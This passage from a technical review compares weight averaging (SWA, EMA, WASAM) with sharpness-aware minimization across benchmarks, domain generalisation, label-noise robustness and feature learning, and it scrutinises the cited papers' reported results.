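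Weight averaging can greatly improve accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.05. The individual checkpoints had an accuracy of about 65%, but averaging the weights of those from epoch 140 onwards produced a model with 81.7%. Ordinary training with a decaying learning rate reached 80.8%.

Averaging does most of its work in the steep directions. Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Switch EMA*, give a formula for the noise that remains on a quadratic loss. In the notation used here, an EMA multiplies the variance of the weights in a direction with curvature λ by

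[(1 − α)/(1 + α)] × [1 + α(1 − ηλ)] / [1 − α(1 − ηλ)]

With η = 0.05 and α = 0.99, this factor is 0.015 for a curvature of 10 and 0.91 for a curvature of 0.02. In the river-valley picture, averaging cancels the bouncing between the sides and keeps most of the progress along the floor.

Lowering the learning rate has much the same effect as averaging, and Morales-Brotons and colleagues found that averaging can replace the last phase of the decay. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with a cosine schedule. The EMA was most accurate at epoch 150, while the learning rate was still fairly high, and then lost accuracy until it matched the ordinary network. As the rate approaches zero, recent checkpoints become almost identical, so averaging them has little effect. This probably explains why Izmailov and colleagues found that an EMA of a run with a decaying rate was no better than SGD.

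SWA often has a slightly higher training loss than SGD but a lower test error, so noise reduction does not fully explain its benefit. Izmailov and colleagues plotted training loss and test error along the line between the two solutions. The SGD solution lay near the edge of a flat region, next to a steep rise in training loss, and the SWA solution lay well inside. The test error curve had a similar shape but was shifted sideways, so the point with the lowest training loss was far from the point with the lowest test error. These results from real networks match the informal argument for flat minima.

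A rival explanation is that SWA approximates an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged. If each checkpoint is written as w_SWA + Δᵢ, the Δᵢ sum to zero, so the first-order terms cancel when the predictions are expanded around w_SWA and averaged. The ensemble's prediction then differs from the averaged network's only by terms of order Δ². When Izmailov and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-164, the averaged network and the ensemble assigned the same label to 95.3% of test images, while consecutive ensemble members agreed on at most 87.3%. Some of SWA's gain may therefore have little to do with flatness.

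SWA raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 over SGD by 1.4 points for VGG-16, 1.3 for ResNet-164 and 0.6 for WideResNet-28-10 when both trained for the same number of epochs. With 50% more epochs, which still takes less computation than SAM, the WideResNet's gain rose to 1.3 points.

### The design of the benchmark

Foret and colleagues did not compare SAM with SWA, and neither did the best-known follow-up papers. Kaddour, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, filled this gap with 42 tasks:

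- Eight tasks are supervised image classification. A WideResNet, a PyramidNet, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer each learn CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.
- Twelve are self-supervised. A ResNet-18 learns from unlabelled images by one of six methods, on two datasets.
- Ten are language tasks. The language model RoBERTa handles eight of them, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and a question-answering model handles two.
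- Twelve use graphs, which consist of nodes and links. The tasks include predicting the functions of proteins from their interactions.

Each result is the mean of at least three runs with different random seeds. Kaddour and colleagues used held-out data to choose SAM's radius ρ from five values between 0.01 and 0.2, although two of the radii in their appendix are 0.15, which is not one of the five. For SWA, they chose when to start averaging from four options: after 50%, 60%, 75% or 90% of training. They also averaged the checkpoints of SAM runs, a combination they call WASAM.

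WASAM's weight averaging should help because SAM with a fixed radius keeps bouncing from one side of a valley to the other. In the earlier one-weight example, it alternates between −0.017 and 0.017, and the mean of these is the minimum.

All methods ran for the same number of steps, so SAM used about twice as much computation as SWA, which makes SWA preferable when the two are equally accurate. Tuning widens the difference, because trying five radii takes five SAM runs, or the computation of about ten ordinary runs, while a single run can produce the SWA averages for all four starting points.

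### Where the solutions lie

To compare two trained networks, Kaddour and colleagues measured the loss at points on the straight line between their weights:

w(t) = (1 − t) w_A + t w_B

The interpolation gives one network at t = 0 and the other at t = 1. If the loss stays low in between, both networks lie in the same basin. The experiment used a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 and GIN, a graph network, on Code2, where the task is to summarise Python code. All methods started from the same initial weights.

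SWA ended in the same basin as the baseline (the ordinary optimiser without SAM or averaging), while a high barrier separated SAM's solution from the baseline's. Barriers also separated SAM runs with different radii from each other, so the barrier between SAM and the baseline does not show that SAM had found a special kind of basin. The result is consistent with the late-switching experiments of Zhou and colleagues, where SAM started from a nearly finished SGD solution and stayed in its basin.

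SAM's solution lay close to a steep side of its basin. Moving a tenth of the way towards the baseline gave about twice the loss of an equal move in the opposite direction. The loss around SWA's solution was almost symmetrical, and averaging the SAM checkpoints removed most of the asymmetry around SAM's.

The largest Hessian eigenvalue tells a slightly different story. Kaddour and colleagues computed it separately for each training batch and took the median:

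| Median largest eigenvalue | Baseline | SWA | SAM | WASAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 673 | 265 | 237 | 117 |
| GIN, Code2 | 16.65 | 16.79 | 11.31 | 9.96 |

The order of the eigenvalues matches the order of the accuracies on CIFAR-100, but on Code2 it does not match the order of the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. SWA raised F1 by 0.83 points on Code2 and left the eigenvalue unchanged, while SAM lowered the eigenvalue by a third and raised F1 by 0.57 points.

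Kaddour and colleagues describe SAM's solution on Code2 as a saddle point because the loss curved downwards in many directions. Such directions, which correspond to negative Hessian eigenvalues, are common in trained networks, so the loss itself is more informative. SAM's training loss was 0.178, while the lowest loss in a random plane through its solution was 0.067. SWA's training loss was 0.066, close to the lowest value in its own plane (0.061). SAM still had a better F1 score than the baseline, despite stopping far above a minimum.

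### Results by domain

The counts and means below are calculated from the published results. The means mix accuracy with other scores out of 100, so they are only a rough guide.

| Domain | Tasks above baseline: SWA | SAM | WASAM | Mean change in points: SWA | SAM | WASAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised images (8) | 5 | 8 | 8 | +0.50 | +0.74 | +0.87 |
| Self-supervised images (12) | 9 | 11 | 10 | +0.41 | +0.19 | +0.40 |
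| Language (10) | 5 | 9 | 9 | −0.02 | +0.49 | +0.42 |
| Graphs (12) | 10 | 5 | 10 | +0.50 | +0.13 | +0.60 |
| All (42) | 29 | 33 | 37 | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.55 |

SAM and SWA produced the same average gain over the 42 tasks, but SAM used twice the computation. Results differed greatly between domains, so the average is of limited use for choosing a method for a single task.

On CIFAR-100, SWA and SAM produced similar gains for convolutional networks. The WideResNet's baseline accuracy was 80.93%, which SWA raised by 1.62 points, SAM by 1.82 and WASAM by 2.24. The PyramidNet started at 80.86% and gained 1.88, 2.33 and 2.60 points respectively. SWA achieved between 80% and 90% of SAM's improvement with almost no extra computation. On CIFAR-10, SAM raised the WideResNet's accuracy by 0.34 points, while SWA lowered it by 0.05.

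SAM scored higher than SWA on every language task. Kaddour and colleagues count SAM as the best of all methods on seven of the ten. That count seems to include near-ties with WASAM, because SAM and WASAM each have the highest mean score on five. Some of the largest gains are uncertain. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, SAM gained 1.57 points with a standard error of 1.20. Its gain of 0.89 on the question-answering set TriviaQA is much more certain, with a standard error of 0.03.

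SWA also failed to help the vision transformer, whose accuracy fell by 0.04 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.12 on CIFAR-100. Kaddour and colleagues conclude that SWA does not work well with transformers. But every transformer in the benchmark started from pretrained weights, so the tests can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of fine-tuning. The vision transformer trained for 12,500 steps of 100 images, about 25 epochs, and averaging began 75% of the way through. Its average therefore included about six checkpoints, all from a phase when the learning rate was already low, while the WideResNet's included about 80. Averaging so few checkpoints that were so similar could hardly change a network of any architecture.

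The pattern reversed on the twelve graph tasks, where SWA beat the baseline on ten. Kaddour and colleagues report that SAM did so on four, although their table shows five, including one gain of 0.08 with a standard error of 0.09. On Molpcba, where the task is to predict properties of molecules, SWA raised one network's score by 1.90 points and SAM lowered it by 0.13.

Results could even flip within one dataset. Citation2 asks which papers cite each other. With a GCN, a standard graph network, SAM gained 1.32 points and SWA lost 0.05. With SAGE, a network that combines information from neighbouring nodes differently, SWA gained 1.15 and SAM lost 0.31. Kaddour and colleagues attribute this to the architecture and write that they kept everything else fixed. Their appendix lists different settings for the two networks:

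| Setting on Citation2 | GCN | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 256 | 512 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Dropout | 0 | 0.2 |

Any of these could affect SAM or SWA, so the reversal is real but its cause is unknown.

On three tasks, neither SWA nor SAM beat the baseline. Kaddour and colleagues examined one of them, a SAGE network on the protein-function dataset OGB-Proteins. Its baseline score of 77.79 fell by 0.17 with SWA and 0.02 with SAM. Along the lines between the solutions, the lowest training loss and the lowest test loss were in quite different places, so a flat region of the training loss was no guide to test performance here. The tuned settings were already the smallest SAM radius (0.01) and the latest start for averaging (90%), the options closest to using neither method.

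### Checking the headline claims

Kaddour and colleagues report that averaging SAM checkpoints (WASAM) "often improves over SWA or SAM alone", on 39 of 42 tasks. That is the number of tasks where WASAM beat the worse of SWA and SAM, which is a low bar, and it should be 38 according to the published means. WASAM beat both methods on 20 tasks, fell between them on 18 and did worse than both on four.

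Comparing WASAM with SAM alone is more useful, because someone already running SAM can average its checkpoints with almost no extra computation. WASAM beat SAM on 30 of the 42 tasks, including 11 of the 12 graph tasks. It beat SWA on 28 but required twice the computation.

They also state that the methods lowered performance by 0.30 points at worst and raised it by 2.60 at best. But their tables show larger losses. SAM lost 0.33 and 0.31 points on two graph tasks, and WASAM lost 0.46 on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence implies another. The largest gains are still several times the largest losses.

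This finding holds up less well outside the main benchmark. In an appendix, they trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 with AdamW instead of SGD. SWA raised accuracy by 0.57 points, while SAM lowered it by 2.29 and WASAM by 1.11. They did a single run, did not tune the radius, and kept the learning rate and other settings from the SGD experiment. AdamW alone reached only 72.1%, compared with 76.1% for SGD. The result suggests that adding SAM to a poorly tuned baseline can reduce accuracy, but it is weak evidence about AdamW in general.

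The main benchmark has a milder version of this problem. Kaddour and colleagues mostly took the learning rate, weight decay and other shared settings from earlier work and did not retune them for each method, which they say would have taken too many runs. They acknowledge that this may have harmed the flat-minimum methods, though retuning might also have improved the baseline.

The benchmark may have put SWA at a disadvantage. Izmailov and colleagues designed SWA for a constant or cyclical learning rate, but the benchmark averaged weights from the ordinary run, in which the rate decays. In another appendix, Kaddour and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and held the rate at 0.05 for the last quarter of training. This made SWA 0.66 points worse. However, they tested only one network and one constant rate. The cosine schedule would have lowered the rate from 0.1 to about 0.015 by that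 point, so 0.05 was more than three times as high. A lower constant rate might still have helped.

### Unseen domains

The benchmark left out domain generalisation, where the test images differ in kind from the training images, because *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) had already compared SAM with averaging in that setting. *SWAD* used five domain generalisation datasets, including PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. A network trains on three of these styles and is tested on the fourth.

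SWAD changes SWA in two ways. It adds the weights to the mean after every step, because fine-tuning on these small datasets yields few epochs to average. It also chooses the averaging interval automatically, to keep overfitted weights out of the mean. Averaging starts when the loss on held-out images from the training domains stops falling, and ends when that loss has risen by 20% or 30%.

| Accuracy on unseen domains | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Mean |
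|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 77.5% | 66.5% | 46.1% | 40.9% | 63.3% |
| SAM | 85.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% | 43.3% | 44.3% | 64.5% |
| SWA | 86.9% | 76.6% | 69.3% | 49.2% | 45.9% | 65.6% |
| SWAD | 88.1% | 79.1% | 70.6% | 50.0% | 46.5% | 66.9% |
| SAM with SWAD | 87.1% | 78.5% | 69.9% | 45.3% | 46.5% | 65.5% |

The ordinary-training baseline in the first row is low, which exaggerates the other methods' gains. It comes from an earlier benchmark that trained for 5,000 steps on DomainNet, whereas Cha and colleagues trained for 15,000. When they reran ordinary training, its accuracy rose to 44.0% on DomainNet and its mean accuracy to 64.2%. Against this baseline, SAM's advantage is 0.3 points instead of 1.2, and SWAD's is 2.7.

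In Cha and colleagues' experiments, averaging the weights from a SAM run improved on SAM alone but did worse than averaging the weights from ordinary training, unlike in most of Kaddour and colleagues' tasks. Cha and colleagues suggest that SAM makes the weights along a run less diverse, which leaves less to gain from averaging. They used default settings for the combination instead of tuning it, so poor tuning could explain part of the shortfall.

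The two studies disagree about which method finds flatter solutions. Cha and colleagues measured the average rise in loss over 100 random perturbations of a given length and found SWA's solutions flatter than SAM's. Kaddour and colleagues compared the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and found SAM's solutions slightly flatter. The studies used different tasks, but the two results could both hold even on the same task, because random perturbations reflect the Hessian's trace, while SAM acts most strongly on its largest eigenvalue.

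Cha and colleagues justify SWAD by bounding the error in a new domain in terms of the worst-case loss within a radius of the weights. SAM minimises that same worst-case loss but did worse than SWAD on four of the five collections, so the bound does not explain why averaging did better.

### Newer evidence on EMA

Unlike ordinary EMA, Li and colleagues' Switch EMA feeds the average back into training by replacing the current weights with the averaged ones at the end of every epoch. They report better results than ordinary EMA and faster convergence on tasks from image classification to language modelling, without computing a second gradient. Morales-Brotons and colleagues had tried a similar reset and found no benefit, because noisy SGD steps quickly undid it. The two findings conflict, so Switch EMA needs independent tests before it counts as an improvement on a plain average.

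Ratchatorn and Tanaka (2026), in *EMASAM*, compared SGD, EMA and SAM with a method that combines the last two. EMASAM also perturbs the weights before computing a gradient, but the direction comes from the average and not from the loss. It computes the gradient at

w_EMA + ρ (w − w_EMA) / ‖w − w_EMA‖

This point lies on the line from the average through the current weights. Ratchatorn and Tanaka reason that the current weights are less stable than the average, so moving from the average towards them leads to higher loss. Finding the point needs no gradient, so each step takes one backward pass, as in ordinary training.

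| Accuracy | Ordinary | EMA | SAM | EMASAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 77.62% | 79.25% | 79.80% | 79.87% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 77.21% | 81.50% | 79.41% | 82.34% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 81.50% | 81.96% | 84.05% | 82.96% |
| PyramidNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 75.92% | 80.74% | 79.15% | 81.86% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.45% | 76.51% | 76.71% | 76.87% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 69.16% | 71.04% | 71.19% | 72.00% |

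In the last row, a ViT-B/16 trained from scratch for 300 epochs gained 1.9 points from a plain EMA, almost as much as the 2.0 it gained from SAM. So averaging can help a transformer, which supports the view that short fine-tuning runs were the problem in the 42-task benchmark.

The comparison is weaker evidence that EMA can replace SAM, because Ratchatorn and Tanaka fixed SAM's radius at 0.05 throughout. Chen and colleagues had gained 5.3 points from SAM with the same architecture, and Kaddour and colleagues cite that work as an example where the best radius lay outside the range Foret and colleagues had tried. A tuned SAM might therefore have beaten EMA by a wide margin. Ratchatorn and Tanaka did not tune EMA either. They used a decay of 0.99 throughout, whereas Morales-Brotons and colleagues got their best ResNet-18 accuracy with 0.998.

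On the smaller datasets, SAM beat EMA in twelve of the sixteen comparisons, including all eight on Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and EMNIST (handwritten characters). EMA won with the ResNet-50 and the PyramidNet on both CIFAR sets. On EMNIST, EMA did worse than plain SGD for all four networks. The batches held only 32 images, so there may have been more noise than usual for averaging to remove.

EMASAM had the highest accuracy in five of the six rows above, with half as many gradient computations as SAM. Its result for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 is probably too optimistic, because Ratchatorn and Tanaka chose the radius of 2.0 from nine values on this same task and reported the best accuracy from that search, 82.34%, as the final result. They kept the same radius for every other network and dataset, so those comparisons do not have this problem.

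## Wrong labels and neglected features

SAM's gains over SGD are largest when some training labels are wrong, reaching tens of percentage points, compared with one or two on typical clean image benchmarks. In this setting, test accuracy often peaks in the middle of training, long before the weights converge, so the flatness of the final minimum cannot fully explain the gain. Researchers have therefore examined which training examples and features most influence each update.

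### Training on flipped labels

Foret and colleagues randomly flipped a fraction of CIFAR-10's training labels, left the test set clean and trained a ResNet-32 for 200 epochs. The table also includes results for mixup and for MentorMix, which was designed to handle wrong labels and combines mixup with a second network that weights the examples.

| Test accuracy by share of flipped labels | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
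|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 84.8% | 68.8% | 48.2% | 26.2% |
| Mixup, run by Foret and colleagues | 93.0% | 90.0% | 83.8% | 70.2% |
| Mixup, earlier published result | 94.0% | 91.5% | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| SAM | 95.1% | 93.4% | 90.5% | 77.9% |
| SAM, trained twice | 95.4% | 94.2% | 91.8% | 79.9% |
| MentorMix, earlier published result | 95.6% | 94.2% | 91.3% | 81.0% |

In the "trained twice" row, a second network learns from scratch on the labels that the first one predicts. This brings SAM level with MentorMix at 40% and 60%, but takes about as much computation as four SGD runs.

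An accuracy of 77.9% is possible with four fifths of the labels wrong because the correct label can still be the most common one in each class. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine classes, each wrong label is given to about 9% of a class's images, while 20% keep the correct one. A network can therefore still learn the correct labels, and SGD scores badly because it goes on to memorise the wrong ones.

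SAM's lead over SGD is very large, but SGD is a weak baseline here. SAM leads the published mixup results by 1.1, 1.9, 3.7 and 1.0 points, and mixup doesn't require a second gradient at each step.

The gain also depends heavily on the radius ρ. These are validation errors for the version of SAM that trains twice. (The original table calls them accuracies, but they match the errors.)

| Share of flipped labels | No SAM | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 |
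|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.0% | 12.8% | 11.6% | 4.6% | 5.3% |
| 40% | 31.2% | 27.8% | 25.6% | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| 60% | 52.3% | 48.9% | 47.1% | 8.7% | 23.3% |
| 80% | 73.5% | 73.1% | 21.0% | 56.1% | 77.1% |

At 80% label noise, only one of the radii tried works well. At the lower noise levels, SAM's usual default radius of 0.05 gives only a small part of the improvement.

Foret and colleagues chose ρ using 5,000 held-out images with correct labels, which a user with a badly labelled dataset may not have. Correct validation labels matter less when the errors are random and evenly spread, because such errors shrink the differences between settings without changing their expected order. At 80% label noise, the 35-point difference between ρ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1 would shrink to about 4 points, still well above the sampling error for 5,000 images. Human labelling mistakes are not evenly spread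 and could favour the wrong value of ρ.

SAM delays memorisation of wrong labels but does not prevent it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used SAM to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 60% of the labels wrong, and the network still began to fit the wrong labels late in training. They conclude that SAM needs early stopping, either by using a validation set or by limiting the number of epochs.

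Two papers repeated the comparison while testing new methods. *Adaptively Sampling-Reusing-Mixing Decomposed Gradients to Speed Up Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2025) confirms the large gain on CIFAR-10 with 80% wrong labels, reporting 28.9% accuracy for SGD and around 70% for SAM. On CIFAR-100 at the same noise level, SAM did worse than SGD, probably because it had trouble converging. *SASSHA* (2025) combines sharpness-aware training with curvature-based step sizes, which beat SAM at every noise level for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100.

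### Correct examples come first

Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, trace the gain to the order in which a network learns its examples. Take a classifier with two classes, a label t of 1 or −1 and an output f whose sign is the prediction. With the logistic loss, one example pushes the weights in the direction

t σ(−t f) ∇f

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and σ(−t f) is the probability the network gives to the class opposite to the label. This probability scales the example's contribution to the loss gradient. The Jacobian ∇f describes how the output changes with the weights.

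Ordinary training then goes through three phases:

1. At the start, the network is undecided and all examples push about equally hard. Most labels are correct, so the correct ones determine the direction.
2. As the network learns the true pattern, σ(−t f) falls towards 0 for correctly labelled examples and rises towards 1 for wrongly labelled ones.
3. Eventually the wrongly labelled minority pushes harder than the majority. The network starts to memorise the wrong labels, and test accuracy falls.

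SAM postpones the third phase. This is easiest to see in a linear model, where f = wᵀx and the Jacobian is the input x. Baek and colleagues study the version of SAM that computes a separate perturbation for each example (m = 1). In the linear model, this perturbation adds a constant inside σ, changing σ(−t f) to σ(−t f + ρ‖x‖).

Suppose the constant is 1 and the network is fairly sure of the true class, with t f = 3 for a correct label and −3 for a wrong one. SAM raises the correct example's push from 0.047 to 0.119, a factor of 2.5, but the wrong one's only from 0.953 to 0.982. If 30% of labels are wrong and the examples are otherwise alike, the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones until the network is 70% confident in the true class under ordinary training, and until it is 81% confident under SAM.

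Baek and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 500 training examples, 40% wrong labels and 1,000 input dimensions, only one of which was informative. The best test accuracy rose steadily as the perturbation radius ρ increased from 0 to 0.18. A single perturbation shared by all examples barely helped unless the radius was very large, because it does not favour well-fitted examples as per-example perturbations do. With a large radius, the shared version reached a flatter solution than the per-example version, as measured by the Hessian trace, but had lower test accuracy.

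### Logits and Jacobian

In a deep network, the perturbation changes both factors of an example's gradient, because it changes the logits (the network's outputs before they become probabilities) and the Jacobian. Baek and colleagues separated the two effects by perturbing one factor at a time. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels and recorded the best test accuracy reached during training.

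| Method | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD | 52.5% |
| SAM in the logit factor only | 54.1% |
| SAM in the Jacobian only | 69.2% |
| Full SAM | 69.5% |
| SGD with a penalty on the last layer | 60.8% |

The reweighting that explains SAM's effect in the linear model also occurs in the ResNet, but it contributes less than 2 of the 17 points. Nearly all of the gain comes from SAM's effect on the Jacobian, which is fixed in a linear model.

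To find out what the Jacobian effect does, Baek and colleagues analysed a two-layer linear network, f = vᵀWx, with hidden activations z = Wx. When only the Jacobian is perturbed, one example pushes the first layer W in the direction

σ(−t f) (t v − ρ z/J) xᵀ

where J is the length of ∇f. The part with t v is the ordinary gradient. The part with −ρ z/J shrinks the hidden activations, and a matching term in the second layer shrinks v. SAM therefore acts like a penalty on the activations and the last-layer weights, which keeps the network's outputs small. Correctly labelled examples then keep some loss, and so some push, even after the network classifies them correctly, while the loss on wrongly labelled ones cannot grow as large. Both norms were also much smaller in a ResNet-18 trained with SAM.

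Adding such a penalty to SGD tests this explanation without needing a second gradient, and the last row of the table gives the result. According to the abstract, alternatives that need less compute "largely recover the benefits", but the penalty recovered 8.3 of the 17 points, or about half. With clean labels it gained about 1 point, compared with 8 for SAM. The penalty therefore accounts for a good part of SAM's advantage with wrong labels but little of it with clean ones.

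The experiment differs from normal practice in ways that probably enlarge the gains. Baek and colleagues used no data augmentation and a constant learning rate, and they replaced batch normalisation because it does not work with per-example perturbations. Their SGD network reached 52.5% accuracy with 30% wrong labels, while Foret and colleagues' SGD network reached 68.8% with 40%. The 8-point gain on clean CIFAR-10 is also far above the usual gain of about 1 point. It is still unknown whether the Jacobian matters as much under the usual training setup. Researchers have since applied the same split to language models.

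Baek and colleagues found that SAM's advantage under wrong labels grew as they went from using 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set to all of it, whereas the clean-label gains on ImageNet shrank with more data. This also suggests that the two kinds of gain have different causes.

### Weakening the updates that fit wrong labels

Luong, Nguyen and Tran (2024), in *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting*, consider this account incomplete, since SAM also strengthens the gradients of wrongly labelled examples. They look at individual weights instead of whole examples. Two images of the same class, one of them wrongly labelled, push a weight for a shared feature in opposite directions. In the linear example above, the net push towards the wrong label is 0.953 − 0.047 = 0.905 in ordinary training and 0.982 − 0.119 = 0.863 with SAM. Both pushes grow with SAM, but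 the correct one grows more, so the net push shrinks by about 5%.

They then measured this in three networks on CIFAR-10 with 50% wrong labels. At any time, 35–45% of the weights had a SAM gradient with the same sign as the SGD gradient but a smaller magnitude. The SGD gradient on these weights increasingly resembled the gradient from the wrongly labelled examples alone, with a cosine similarity that peaked at about 0.7.

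The most informative test restored the SGD values for these weights and kept SAM's for all others. By the end of training, this hybrid had memorised nearly 80% of the wrong labels, compared with about 30% for SAM, and fitted the correct labels about as well. The weakened updates are therefore necessary for SAM's robustness. But the test does not show whether the weakening comes from the logits, as in the linear derivation, or from the Jacobian, which mattered far more in Baek and colleagues' experiment.

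Luong and colleagues also used the finding to develop a method called SANER, which shrinks the same gradient elements further. They report that it memorises fewer wrong labels and generalises better than SAM, without extra gradient computations.

### A proof for a two-layer network

A network can memorise irrelevant details of its training images even when every label is correct. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?*, proved that SAM reduces such memorising in a simplified setting. Each input has P patches. One contains a fixed signal vector μ multiplied by the true label, 1 or −1, and the others contain Gaussian noise ξ with standard deviation σ_p. A small fraction p of the labels is flipped. The network is convolutional, with one trainable layer of ReLU filters and a fixed output layer.

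Two quantities compete during training: how much the filters align with μ, which every example shares, and how much they align with the noise of particular examples. With n training examples in d dimensions, SGD learns well if

n ‖μ‖⁴ ≥ C d P⁴ σ_p⁴

for some constant C. Its test error is then close to p, the lowest possible value when test labels are flipped at the same rate. If the left side is below a similar threshold with a smaller constant, the error is at least p + 0.1, even though the training loss is close to zero. The signal strength that SGD needs grows with the fourth root of d, so sixteen times as many dimensions require twice the signal. For SAM, the requirement hardly depends on d.

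SAM's advantage comes from switching off ReLU units. A filter learns an example's noise only if the inner product of its weights w and the noise vector ξ is positive. SAM's perturbation raises the loss, so it moves the filter away from the noise that helps it fit the current examples. In high dimensions, the noise vectors are so long that even a small perturbation makes the inner product negative. The unit then outputs zero and its gradient for that noise disappears, so the update does not memorise the noise. The network still learns the signal because it is common to all examples.

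The proof assumes very high dimension (d must exceed n², among other conditions), small starting weights, a small learning rate and a radius matched to the problem. It also assumes that training starts with SAM and then switches to SGD. Zhou and colleagues found that this order worked poorly on clean CIFAR data, where they got nearly all of SAM's benefit from using it in the last few epochs. The theorem therefore describes a real advantage, but probably a different one from the benefit of using SAM late in training.

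Chen and colleagues checked the prediction on artificial data with 20 training examples and between 1,000 and about 20,000 dimensions. SAM had low test error over a wider range of signal strengths than gradient descent did. They flipped no labels, so the test supports the claim about noise in the inputs but not the one about wrong labels.

*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) extends the theory to unlearning, which uses further training to remove the influence of chosen examples. On the examples to be forgotten, SAM loses its protection against noise and needs as strong a signal as SGD does. It still learns the signal in the remaining examples more effectively than SGD.

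### Easy and hard features

Many datasets contain several features that predict the label. With ordinary training, a network tends to learn the simplest one and neglect the rest, which is known as simplicity bias. The neglected features matter if the simple one stops being reliable on new data. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) argue in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* that SAM weakens the influence of features the network has already learned, which helps it learn harder ones.

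Suppose a network's output is v_easy Φ_easy + v_hard Φ_hard, where each Φ is what the network has learned about one feature and each v is a last-layer weight. For an example with label 1, let Φ_easy be 2, Φ_hard be 0.2 and both weights be 1. SAM lowers each weight in proportion to its Φ, because that raises the loss fastest. If SAM perturbs only the last layer, with a radius of 0.5, v_easy drops to 0.50 and v_hard to 0.95.

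This has two effects on the gradient:

- The example counts for more. The output falls from 2.2 to about 1.2, so σ(−output), the factor that sets its push, rises from 0.10 to 0.23.
- The hard feature gets a larger share of the push, because the gradient for each feature is proportional to its perturbed weight.

Together they strengthen learning of the hard feature by a factor of 2.2 and of the easy one by only 1.2.

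Springer and colleagues tested the mechanism on artificial data with two features, either of which was enough to predict the label. The easy one was separable by a straight line, and the hard one was arranged in a spiral. SGD learned the spiral poorly, and the last-layer version of SAM learned it better as ρ increased. Adding either of the two effects to SGD improved its learning of the spiral by a similar amount, and adding both matched SAM.

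Springer and colleagues measured feature quality on four image datasets with a probe, a linear classifier trained on the network's internal representation. The two features were uncorrelated in the probe's training data, so the probe could not use one as a substitute for the other. CelebA contains faces, and Waterbirds contains birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The other two datasets join a handwritten digit to a photograph or an item of clothing. The table gives probe errors, with standard deviations over four runs for the harder feature.

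| Dataset (easier feature, harder feature) | Easier: SGD | Easier: SAM | Harder: SGD | Harder: SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour, gender) | 10.9% | 8.7% | 20.9 ± 0.9% | 15.1 ± 1.1% |
| Waterbirds (bird, background) | 11.7% | 7.8% | 21.8 ± 1.0% | 19.7 ± 2.0% |
| CIFAR-MNIST (digit, vehicle) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 12.7 ± 1.1% | 10.2 ± 0.5% |
| FMNIST-MNIST (digit, clothing) | 5.8% | 0.3% | 11.6 ± 1.9% | 10.5 ± 0.4% |

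The gains on the harder feature are clear for CelebA and CIFAR-MNIST, but on the other two datasets they are about as large as the variation between runs. On those two, SAM also improved the easier feature more than the harder one, which suggests that it improved features in general rather than shifting learning from the easier feature to the harder one. SAM and SGD trained for the same number of epochs, so part of the gain could come from SAM's extra computation per epoch.

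The evidence for the mechanism is also weaker on real images than on the spiral. On CelebA and Waterbirds, SAM made the examples' influence on training more even, but the change in each feature's share of that influence could not be checked because an ordinary network does not keep its features separate.

### Balanced learning in 2026

Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, derived a similar effect for a simplified transformer. Its attention is linear, and it learns features one after another, strongest first. For a feature of strength λ, the weight v grows early in training at a rate proportional to

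- λ²v² with gradient descent
- λ²v² − (2ρ/√3) λ²v with SAM

They measure simplicity bias by how unevenly training time is divided among the features, and prove that SAM divides it more evenly. In simulations, SAM had a lower median test loss over 25 runs.

Judging by the equations, the early effect can be very small. At a given v, SAM slows strong and weak features by the same factor, so it changes their relative learning times only because stronger features stop growing at smaller weights. For example, with strengths of 1 and 0.5, a starting weight of 0.1 and 2ρ/√3 = 0.05, the weaker feature takes 4.09 times as long to learn as the stronger one with gradient descent, and 4.07 times as long with SAM.

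Gangavarapu and colleagues also tried to get the same benefit with less computation. They used a small model to find the examples whose loss falls late, then repeated or augmented these when fine-tuning larger language models. Accuracy on mathematical reasoning rose by up to 18% in relative terms. This shows that giving late-learned examples more weight can help, but not that SAM works for the same reason.

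Learning features more evenly does not always help. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) studies Muon, an optimiser that, like SAM, learns features more evenly than SGD. The task was to classify handwritten digits with an added pixel that predicts the label only in the training data. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because it relied mainly on the digit and ignored the pixel. With a bright pixel, SGD relied mainly on the pixel and Muon did better. The experiment did not include SAM, but the same reasoning applies to any method that balances features.

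### One effect, two consequences

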